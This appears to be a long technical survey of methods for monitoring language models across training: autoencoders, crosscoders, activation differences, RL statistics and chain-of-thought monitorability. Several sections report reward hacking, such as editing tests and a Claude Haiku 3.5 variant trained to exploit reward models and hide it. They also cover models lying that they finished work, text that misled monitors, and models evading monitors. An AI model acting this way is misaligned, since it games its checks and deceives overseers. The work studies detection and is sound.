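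Turns this large do occur early in pre-training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that most features turned by nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000 and rotated more slowly after that. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), a study of models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters, reports that features kept drifting after they had acquired a clear meaning, and settled only late in training.

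Fine-tuning disturbs a dictionary much less. Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders on six base models, which had only been pre-trained, and applied them to the models' chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to conversations increased the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. Autoencoders trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better.

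The old dictionary still fitted, but different features were active. Galichin and colleagues looked at the roughly one in seven tokens on which the two models' activations differed most. They divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got values between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, about 18 to 67 of them would be shared. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and adds few new ones.

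Chopra (2026) similarly found in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* that activations before and after fine-tuning had a very high cosine similarity, but the features that a base-model autoencoder assigned to them diverged significantly. A monitor that compares whole activations might therefore show little change when many features have changed. Part of the divergence may come from the autoencoder itself, since TopK can swap one feature for another after a tiny change in their scores.

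Refusal of harmful requests is an example of reuse that matters for safety. In each of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat models, Galichin and colleagues identified the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the features on each list into the direction closest to the known refusal direction, and tested both directions on the chat model.

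| Direction built from | Safe answers to harmful requests after removing it | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| The chat model's 64 features | about 10% | about 50% |
| The base model's 64 features | about 70% | under 5% |

Before the intervention, all answers to harmful requests were safe. The direction from the chat model's features accounted for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, yet removing it reduced safety as much as removing the refusal direction itself. The base autoencoder thus had features for much of this behaviour before the model learned to refuse. The lists are harder to compare because the team read the chat model at the end of its chat template and the base model at a line break, so some features may differ because of the format.

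Galichin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmful data amplified features for misaligned personas that already existed in the base models. An autoencoder trained on the starting checkpoint could therefore, in principle, detect emergent misalignment, although the very small autoencoders that Nghiem and colleagues tested missed nearly a third of dangerous checkpoints.

A dictionary has no feature for a concept that the model learned after the dictionary was trained. Such a concept ends up partly in the reconstruction error and partly in the existing features closest to it. A rising error is therefore a sign that the dictionary needs replacing, and it takes little compute to track. However, a new concept that rarely occurs would hardly affect the error averaged over many tokens.

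### Crosscoders

Training a new autoencoder at every checkpoint would keep the dictionary up to date, but the features of separate dictionaries don't line up. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn partly different features, so matching them across checkpoints is prone to error. A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Ge and colleagues, who were probably the first to use crosscoders to follow training, define theirs as

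f(x) = σ(Σ_θ W_enc^θ a^θ(x) + b_enc)

â^θ(x) = W_dec^θ f(x) + b_dec^θ

Here θ is a checkpoint, a^θ(x) is its activation on token x, and σ sets weak scores to zero. All checkpoints share the feature activities f(x), but each has its own decoder W_dec^θ, which holds the features' directions at that checkpoint. Training minimizes

Σ_θ ‖a^θ(x) − â^θ(x)‖² + λ Σ_θ Σ_i Ω(f_i(x) · ‖W_dec,i^θ‖)

The first sum is the reconstruction error over all checkpoints. The second penalises active features, where Ω is an increasing function and λ is the weight of the penalty. The decoder norm ‖W_dec,i^θ‖ is the length of feature i's direction at checkpoint θ.

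A plot of a feature's decoder norm over checkpoints shows when the feature appears, strengthens or fades. For example, a feature with an activity of 2 on some token and decoder norms of 0.02, 0.3 and 1 at steps 500, 5,000 and 50,000 contributes vectors of length 0.04, 0.6 and 2 to the three reconstructions. If the model doesn't represent the concept at step 500, a longer vector there would increase both the reconstruction error and the penalty, so training the dictionary shrinks the norm at that step towards zero. The feature keeps the same index in the dictionary even if its direction rotates between checkpoints.

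Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation by training linear probes at each checkpoint to predict from the activations whether a given feature was active. The higher a feature's decoder norm, the lower the probe's error, with an average correlation of −0.87.

### The formation of features during pre-training

Ge and colleagues studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They trained their main crosscoders on a middle layer, using 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. Some features already existed in the randomly initialised network. These weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. Most other features began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some slowly, and usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

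The loss fell fastest before step 1,000, when most features did not yet exist. As it fell, the model's predictions came to match the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, and the loss approached the lowest value possible with those frequencies alone.

Simple features tended to appear first. In the larger model, features that depend on the preceding token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features, which respond to repeated sequences, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from the smaller model. These ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature peaked, so they account for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

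To connect features with performance, the team estimated how much each one contributed to a task:

attr_i(x) = f_i(x) · ∂m/∂f_i(x)

Here m measures how well the model does, for example how strongly it prefers the correct verb form to the wrong one. The formula estimates how far m would fall if the feature were absent. In practice, Ge and colleagues averaged the slope over several points between the feature's actual activity and a comparison value, because a single slope can give a poor estimate.

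One task required the model to choose the right verb after a phrase such as "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the intervening phrase and its end. Different features contributed most at different times. Removing a few dozen of the top features destroyed the model's performance, and keeping only those restored it. These interventions give stronger evidence that the features affect performance than a correlation during training would. However, the tasks were simple, and the method has not been tested in this way on a disposition such as honesty.

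*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares two or three checkpoints at a time and calculates how a feature's effect on a task is divided between them. For one feature, which represents the word fragment "man", the checkpoint at 1 billion training tokens accounted for 52% of the effect, the one at 4 billion for 1% and the one at 286 billion for 46%. A developer who compared only the first and last would have thought the feature was stable. Features also kept developing from detectors of particular tokens into more general concepts after task accuracy had levelled off.

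### Limits of crosscoders

A crosscoder is mainly useful for studying past checkpoints. Its encoder combines activations from every checkpoint in the set, so researchers can't simply apply it to a new one. Memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has about 4.8 billion weights for a single layer, 30 times as many as the whole model, because it has 98,304 features and covers 32 checkpoints with 768 entries per activation.

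*Learning to Read Out* reduces the computation by fitting a crosscoder to the rows of weights that turn the model's final state into a score for each token. This needs only the saved checkpoints, not activations, but it shows only changes in how the model converts that state into token scores.

Some of the differences a crosscoder finds between checkpoints may come from its own training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) found that features that seemed to belong to only one of two models were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many responded to several unrelated things. Changes to the training objective and a synthetic control indicated that the crosscoder's training could partly produce these properties. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a variant for narrow fine-tuning and tests whether its top features change behaviour. In a Llama model trained on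 extreme sports, one of the top three had no measurable effect on misalignment.

Even a real new feature may come from a change in the text rather than in the model. Barez and colleagues describe a way to distinguish these causes. Researchers continue training a base model's autoencoder on the base model with new data, the fine-tuned model with old data, and the fine-tuned model with new data. If a feature appears only with the fine-tuned model and new data together, fine-tuning probably introduced it.

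### A dictionary from the end of training

Sawmya and colleagues used less compute by training one autoencoder on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applying it to 24 earlier checkpoints. The inputs were 26,074 exam questions from two benchmarks, and the autoencoder had only 512 features, with k set to 1. The table shows the share of labelled concepts that were active.

| Training step | Active concepts |
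|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | under 3% |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | up 19.4 points |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | up 17.5 points |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | down 31.8 points |
| 30,000 to 40,000 | up 55.9 points |
| 143,000 | over 99% |

Physics, mathematics and law had some active concepts from the first steps, while history, biology and chemistry had none until about step 10,000.

These dates may be too late, because a concept counts as active only if the earlier checkpoint represents it in a direction close to the one in the final model. An early checkpoint could represent a concept in another direction and seem to lack it, as in the example of legal language. Ge and colleagues, who allowed directions to change, found that most features formed around step 1,000, much earlier than the largest jump here. The studies used models of different sizes and looked at different kinds of features, so their results don't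 directly contradict each other, but part of the jump at step 40,000 may be existing features rotating into their final directions.

Fewer than 5% of concepts were active in models below 200 million parameters, compared with about 95% at 410 million. To apply the same dictionary to every model, the researchers first rotated each model's activations to match those of the largest model. The comparison across sizes therefore has a similar weakness, because it also depends on how well the rotation worked. Features from early layers faded in the middle of the network and partly returned near the output, so developers who monitor only one layer could miss a feature that is active in others.

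### Activation differences after narrow fine-tuning

The simplest open-ended comparison doesn't need a dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the change in a middle layer:

δ̄_j = average over texts of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before)

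Here j is the position. The texts varied widely and were unrelated to the fine-tuning topic, so the average mainly reflects what fine-tuning added to every input.

The team turned this vector into words in two ways. With a technique called Patchscope, they inserted the vector into the model while it processed a prompt that repeats words, and recorded which words the model predicted next. They also steered the model with the vector while it answered unrelated requests. In a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced "stocks", "options" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began, "Triple the risk to make returns?"

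The researchers tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six were emergently misaligned, six concealed a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been trained to do, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5, with 2 meaning that GPT-5 had identified the broad aim.

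| Information given to GPT-5 | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, five questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

For the six misaligned models, GPT-5 recognised harmful training data or abnormal behaviour in three cases without asking any questions.

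Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. When every training example has the same topic, a model can reduce its loss by favouring that topic on every input. To test this, they restored the original model's activations along the direction of the difference. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose, as expected, and the loss on ordinary text fell in two of the three models. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the activations had changed so much that restoring them along any direction tended to damage the model.

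Training on varied text should therefore weaken the trace. The team mixed pre-training text into 40,000 examples that taught false facts. Even one pre-training text for every ten examples reduced the trace substantially, and with equal amounts, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The models still learned the false facts to some extent, but less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. So a missing trace is not evidence that a model has learned nothing unwanted.

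Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics and aims, left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models trained in the usual way. This warning applies to much of the research on monitoring. The misaligned models that Minder and colleagues studied were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, the same topics on which Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor. That monitor may work less well on mixed data if a constant shift towards the topic contributed to its success.

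Developers also usually know what their training data are about, so recovering the topic helps mainly when the data contain something they have overlooked, such as a harmful subset or a formatting error.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists three interpretability tools that the company used to investigate the model's behaviour: sparse autoencoder features; attribution graphs, which trace how features influence an answer; and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic also used features to flag unusual records from reinforcement learning.

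The Opus 4.6 audit also used natural language autoencoders. Like a sparse autoencoder, this method compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the intermediate step is a short text. A copy of the model, called the activation verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a description. The activation reconstructor, a second copy that stops at the layer being studied, reads the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes

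L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the text that the verbalizer wrote, and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The objective doesn't require readable text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. In early experiments without this step, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction improved. After training on the summaries alone, reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variation in activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80%.

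In the language-switching case, the team studied five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The team suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some fine-tuning examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and it later found such examples. The team measured mentions of languages within transcripts, not changes in features between checkpoints. The switching was already visible in the model's answers, so the descriptions helped to explain it but did not detect it.

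In a harder test, researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning, and to conceal this. An investigating agent with access to a natural language autoencoder's descriptions could find the root cause without seeing training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the result depended on the layer, and when the natural language autoencoder was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, its descriptions did not mention reward models.

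The team also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the model's behaviour. They edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time, sometimes with odd wording.

The main problem is that descriptions contain false statements. For a text about Korean history, one description included a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were true more often than isolated ones. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Researchers can check a statement about the input by reading the input, but they can't check a statement about what the model believes that way. The verbalizer is a language model,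 so it may also infer something that the activation does not contain.

As with an old dictionary, an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint may not work as well on later ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders seem to work on related versions of a model but didn't study this carefully. If the descriptions change between two checkpoints, the model may have changed or the verbalizer may fit it less well. Measuring reconstruction error at both checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations.

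### Frequent readings and follow-up

The table lists the compute for set-up separately from the compute for each later reading, using the earlier rule of 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. The set-up figures for the sparse autoencoder and the crosscoder include only collecting activations, not training the dictionary.

| Method | Set-up | Reading a new checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
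| Sparse autoencoder, 2 billion tokens | 4,000,000,000N | 11,500N for the usual reference prompts, plus a few per cent |
| Crosscoder, 32 checkpoints, 800 million tokens | 51,200,000,000N | Requires new training |
| Activation difference, 10,000 texts, five tokens each | 100,000N | 100,000N |
| Natural language autoencoder | Training two copies of the model | 1,000N for each activation described |

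Once trained, a sparse autoencoder can run as often as the trait monitor. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 entries per activation, scoring all 65,536 features adds about 3% to the compute of a forward pass. Setting up the autoencoder takes about as much compute as 670 steps of the large training run in the earlier example, so it makes sense only if the dictionary remains valid for a long time.

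Activation differences take very little work to set up. A reading every ten steps would add about 0.2% to the compute for the large run, but about 50% for the small fine-tuning run unless developers used fewer texts. A program can compute the vector at every checkpoint and run the steering and the investigating agent only if the vector changes unexpectedly.

Natural language autoencoders are better suited to follow-up than to routine monitoring. The reinforcement learning used to train one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. For each description, the verbalizer has to generate about 500 tokens one by one. Describing the last token of 115 reference prompts takes 115,000N operations, ten times as many as an ordinary reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to describe every token during a large reinforcement-learning run, and impractical even for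 a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. After an alarm, a developer could instead describe only the tokens on which the changed features are active. Crosscoders are also better suited to this later stage, when all the checkpoints of interest are available.

Comparing outputs may be enough if a change is already visible in them. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens, and describes earlier internal comparisons as either too compute-intensive or hard to interpret after complex fine-tuning. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods of comparing versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one using a sparse autoencoder and the other using a language model to describe the differences. Both showed that the newer version used more tables, and a manual check confirmed that the share of responses with tables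 rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The two methods were about equally accurate.

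## What do these signals show during reinforcement learning?

In pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, developers choose the training text before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of the text, and what it writes changes as it learns. For example, a coding agent might write programs that crash in its first hundred steps and later spend its time reading test files. Its average activations would then change even if each text still produced the same activations. A developer who sees the signals change has to work out whether the model changed or only the text it was processing.

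### Separating the model from its situations

Let D₀ be a sample of transcripts from the starting model and D_k a sample from the model at step k. If h₀ and h_k are the activations of the two models, the total change splits into two parts:

mean of h_k on D_k − mean of h₀ on D₀ = [mean of h_k − h₀ on D_k] + [mean of h₀ on D_k − mean of h₀ on D₀]

The first bracket is the change due to the weights, and the second is the change due to the transcripts, measured with the starting model. Suppose the reading along a power-seeking direction rises from 1.0 to 1.8 during a run, and the starting model gives 1.6 on the new transcripts. Then 0.6 of the increase comes from the transcripts and 0.2 from the weights.

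Fixed reference prompts make the second bracket zero because every checkpoint processes the same texts, so any difference must come from the weights. But the 115 prompts that Nghiem and colleagues used are single questions. An agent may behave differently only after forty failed attempts at a task, when it finds that it can edit the tests, and short prompts never put the model in that position. Similarly, the mouse in the gridworld study would look competent if every reference maze had the cheese in the corner.

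Developers could also use whole transcripts as reference inputs, including some that reach unusual situations. The later model might never have written those transcripts, so its activations on them may not match those in its own work. Developers could instead run the newest transcripts through both the current and the starting model, which measures the first bracket directly. However, a 50,000-token transcript takes at least 100,000N operations per model, almost nine times as many as a reading on the 115 prompts.

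### Reward, entropy and KL divergence

Developers usually follow a reinforcement-learning run with three statistics that take little extra work. The first is the average reward, the score that the training procedure gives to the model's outputs. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model play from the same starting conditions several times and compares the results:

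advantage of game i = reward of game i − average reward of its group

Training makes the choices in games with a positive advantage more likely. Each step used 8 groups of 16 games.

The same arithmetic shows how a bad habit can take hold before it is noticeable in the average reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and only one output in such a batch succeeds, which it does by cheating. Its advantage is 15/16. The other outputs in its group get −1/16, and those in the other seven groups get 0. The cheating output receives by far the strongest reinforcement in the batch but raises the average reward by only 1/128.

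A rising reward can also have several causes. In the Diplomacy run, the model gained 1.0 for each supply centre it captured and 0.02 for each message it sent in a movement phase, so fifty messages earned as much as the basic reward for a centre. Recording each component separately would show whether captures or messages raised the reward, and would add almost no overhead. However, this only works for components that someone has defined.

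The second statistic, entropy, measures how spread out the model's choices are. At each position it is −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, and developers average it over many positions. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, while one token with a probability of 0.97 and three with 0.01 each give 0.17. Low entropy means that the model has settled on a narrow range of outputs, which may be good or bad.

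KL divergence compares the current model with the starting one:

KL(π_k ‖ π₀) = average over y drawn from π_k of [log π_k(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

Here x is a prompt, y is an output, and π_k(y | x) is the probability the model at step k gives to y. A program estimates the divergence by sampling outputs from the current model, scoring them with both models and averaging the difference in scores. The table applies the formula to a model that repeatedly chooses between two options.

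| Behaviour | Probability at start | Probability later | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | 1% | 50% | 0.06 to 0.69 | 1.61 |
| A new style of code comments | 1% | 50% | 0.06 to 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Editing the tests | 0.01% | 1% | 0.001 to 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Editing the tests | 50% | 99% | 0.69 to 0.06 | 0.64 |

The first two rows are identical because KL divergence measures how much the model's behaviour has changed, not what the change means. In the third row, a dangerous behaviour becomes a hundred times more common but hardly affects the result. Entropy rises in the first row and falls in the last, although cheating becomes more common in both. A behaviour that appears only in situations the sampled prompts don't cover does not affect any of these numbers.

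Computing KL divergence requires one extra forward pass per output, using the starting model. Doing this for every output adds about 25% to the compute for generating outputs and training on them, while doing it for a random 1% adds about 0.25%. Some training procedures already compute KL divergence because they penalise it to keep the model close to its starting point, but Yan and colleagues applied no such penalty.

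### Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), Golechha and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the open models OLMo and GPT-OSS to hack rewards, and reported misalignment beyond the trained behaviour. A monitor for reward hacking might therefore also warn of wider misalignment, if the hacking comes first.

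*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simple way to estimate when hacking starts. A language model reads three examples, including their written reasoning and final answers, from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps and marks the steps where it finds evidence of hacking. The estimated onset is the earliest marked step that later steps support. The method needs only 48 examples per run, but three per step is a small sample. If 10% of outputs are hacks, all three will be clean 73% of the time. The method also can't identify the onset as it happens, because it requires evidence from later steps.

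Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, look for hacking in the activations instead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B with LoRA. For each model, one adapter learned from ordinary instructions and another from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit weak scoring criteria. The researchers then ran both adapters on identical prompts and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations in each monitored layer. A linear classifier turns the features into a probability:

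p(t, ℓ) = σ(w_ℓ · PCA(z(t, ℓ)) + b_ℓ)

Here z(t, ℓ) holds the standardised features at token t in layer ℓ, and PCA reduces them to their main axes of variation. The parameters w_ℓ and b_ℓ are learned, and σ converts the result to a probability. The monitor averages these probabilities over all tokens and layers, and flags the output if the average is at least 0.5.

To test transfer, the team trained more adapters on mixtures in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples were hacks. The team built the monitor without using any of these adapters. The table gives the F1 score of the monitor's decisions against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses.

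| Hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor's average probability also rose with the share of hacking examples, almost steadily in Falcon and Llama and with some levelling off in Qwen. This suggests that the classifiers also work on models with a weaker tendency to hack.

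The F1 scores are harder to interpret. Guan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Monitorability* that F1 ignores correct decisions not to raise an alarm and depends on how common the behaviour is. If 90% of an adapter's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.95. If a model never hacks and the monitor never flags anything, F1 is 0/0, so the perfect scores in the first row may partly reflect a convention for scoring that case. The classifiers also learned to tell which adapter produced an activation, not which answers were hacks, and the adapters differ in style as well as honesty, even on identical prompts.

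The timing of the signal within an answer varied by model. When the models reasoned before answering, the probability peaked early in Llama and late in Qwen. In Falcon, it rose late after training on few hacks and stayed more even after training on many. Written reasoning strengthened the signal in the Llama and Falcon adapters trained on 5% or 10% hacks, but not in the control adapters. Wilhelm and colleagues describe the monitor as an earlier signal than the final output, but the F1 scores come from averages over complete answers, so they don't show how well it would work partway through one.

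The monitor reads activations while the models generate text. These models learned to hack from examples through supervised fine-tuning, and the study includes no reinforcement-learning run. Applying the monitor to successive checkpoints from such a run would show when the signal rises relative to the reward and to the first confirmed hack. It would also show how well the monitor works on hacks the model discovered for itself, and whether the autoencoders still fit the model after many updates.

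*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) shows that activation probes can run during reinforcement learning. It trains its main probes on data from outside the environment, so the developer doesn't need examples of the particular loophole, and sets the alarm threshold at 5% false positives on validation data. With 128 outputs per step, that rate would give about six false alarms per step, so a developer would have to track the share of flagged outputs rather than react to each one. The experiments use the monitors to change the training, which puts pressure on the model to evade them.

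### What changed in the Diplomacy transcripts

In the Diplomacy study, Yan and colleagues searched for changes that nobody specified. They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B in two runs of 25 steps, and one run improved the model's play. Most of their analysis covers 900 games from that run. Each transcript contains the agent's reasoning, messages and moves, and the game's responses.

In this study, a separate model, Gemma with 27 billion parameters, processes transcripts from the model in training, and an existing sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features describes Gemma's activations rather than those of the model in training. Reference prompts stay the same while the model changes, but here Gemma stays the same while the transcripts change, so any shift in the features must come from the transcripts. The method can therefore find changes in behaviour without access to the trained model, but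 it can't find an internal change that doesn't affect the text.

For each feature, a program measured how active it was on text the agent wrote and correlated that activity with the training step. A language model then wrote explanations of the most strongly correlated features, rated how interesting they were and grouped similar ones into what Yan and colleagues call meta-features. In a parallel analysis, Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed each game from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then summarised those summaries for each training step. Claude Opus 4.5 read the final summaries and proposed hypotheses about what had changed.

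The autoencoder mostly found the model's habits of expression, such as correcting itself mid-thought, adopting a Napoleonic persona with royal titles, dividing the map into "your area" and "my area", and switching to foreign languages. The summaries described its strategy and errors over longer periods, such as proposing pacts while planning to attack the same powers, expanding in the west, and submitting invalid orders. The study also reports an unexpected case of reward hacking and bugs in the environment.

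Three experts rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They found the meta-features clearer and more helpful than single features and also rated the summaries highly. The team then tested whether the hypotheses were useful for prediction by asking three language models to guess which of two 250-token samples came later, with and without the hypothesis. One sample came from the first five steps and the other from the last five.

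| Source of hypotheses | Hypotheses that significantly improved the guesses |
|---|---|
| Meta-features | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) |

This test favours the autoencoder. The sample meant to match the hypothesis came from a passage where the feature was active, which helps the judges recognise a habit of wording. But a broken promise may take hours of play to unfold and can't appear in 250 tokens. Neither this result nor the experts' approval establishes whether the summaries were right about strategy.

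Both methods did worse in a second study with human participants. Some features that had seemed interesting and helpful, and most hypotheses from the summaries, were "worse than useless" to people, but a subset of the autoencoder's findings helped with prediction. The team also added findings to the instructions of an untrained agent, which raised its score by 14.2%, so at least some of the findings are relevant to performance.

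Even a well-supported change in the transcripts may come from the situations the agent encounters. An agent that captures more territory has more reason to talk about spheres of influence, whether or not its general dispositions have changed. A single successful run also isn't enough to tell which changes would recur with another random seed. Reading a token can take more compute than generating it. Overlapping windows send most tokens through Gemma twice, which takes up to about 108 billion operations per token. The trained model takes about 44 billion to generate one, since only 22 billion of its parameters are active at a time. Stopping Gemma at the middle layer, where the autoencoder reads, would halve Gemma's compute.

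### Written reasoning as a signal

Another signal is the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write before answering. The model generates this text anyway, so monitoring it only requires running a second model to read it. People can also read it directly, whereas a direction or a feature must first be interpreted. But it is an indirect signal of the model's internals, because a model may compute something it never writes down.

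Guan and colleagues, at OpenAI, therefore don't ask whether the reasoning faithfully describes the computation. They measure its monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can use it to predict a specified property of the model's behaviour. Their score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that always raises an alarm scores 0. Unlike F1, the score doesn't change just because the behaviour becomes more common, which makes checkpoints easier to compare.

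The team uses three kinds of test, including outcome-property tests and process tests. In outcome-property tests, the model's actions show whether it did what the monitor is meant to detect. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of this. Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics question that requires one of two theorems. When the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for a known solution in its reasoning. Process tests have no clear negative cases, so the score is only the true positive rate.

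Intervention tests change the prompt and check whether the monitor detects that the change influenced the answer. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, so a monitor gets the maximum sensitivity score if it flags at least 60/85, or 71%, of the D answers given with the hint. In Guan and colleagues' example, the hint actually accounts for 94% of those answers, so the criterion is lenient. But nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused, because some would have been D anyway.

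With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, the reasoning alone was much more informative than the actions and final answers alone. The clearest exception was a set of tasks with missing information or broken tools, where the model could lie simply by claiming it had done the work. Such a lie takes no planning, so it may not appear in the reasoning. While monitoring OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, the team also found a few cases in which text in the final response, apparently aimed at a reward model, misled the monitors.

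### Changes in monitorability during training

Guan and colleagues measured monitorability at successive steps of two large runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose at the start of both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex run. These changes largely followed changes in the length of the reasoning. In the o3 run, scores fell on three artificial tests, and on two of these the model had begun to reason less. They conclude that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, but stress that they studied only two runs.

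In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined the early rise in two much smaller models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B. They trained each on several kinds of data for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and proper format. The table shows the changes in g-mean², averaged across the two models.

| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
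|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gain is the highest score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, and the later gain is measured from that peak. Choosing the highest of several noisy readings makes the early gain look larger and the later one smaller, but the curves show the same pattern of a quick rise followed by a plateau or slight decline.

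The rise in monitorability is not a by-product of better performance. Training Qwen3-4B on science slightly reduced its monitorability on science questions and substantially reduced it on code. The smaller model's average score was 0.21 with hard mathematics problems and 0.39 with easy ones. Raising the limit on response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, but they compared how much models reason when answering rather than changing the training limit.

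Checkpoints with lower entropy were usually easier to monitor. On medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability was about −0.82 in the smaller model. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training narrows the model's reasoning to a few regular patterns that a monitor can read more easily. Gains in monitorability also coincided with more attention to the prompt and less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Most of the tests insert hints into the prompt, so a model could score well by discussing the prompt in detail even if its answer depended little on the reasoning.

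To check for this, the researchers replaced the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and recorded whether the answer changed to match. In Qwen3-4B, the results agreed well with g-mean² on most tasks. In the smaller model, they agreed on mathematics but varied more on other tasks.

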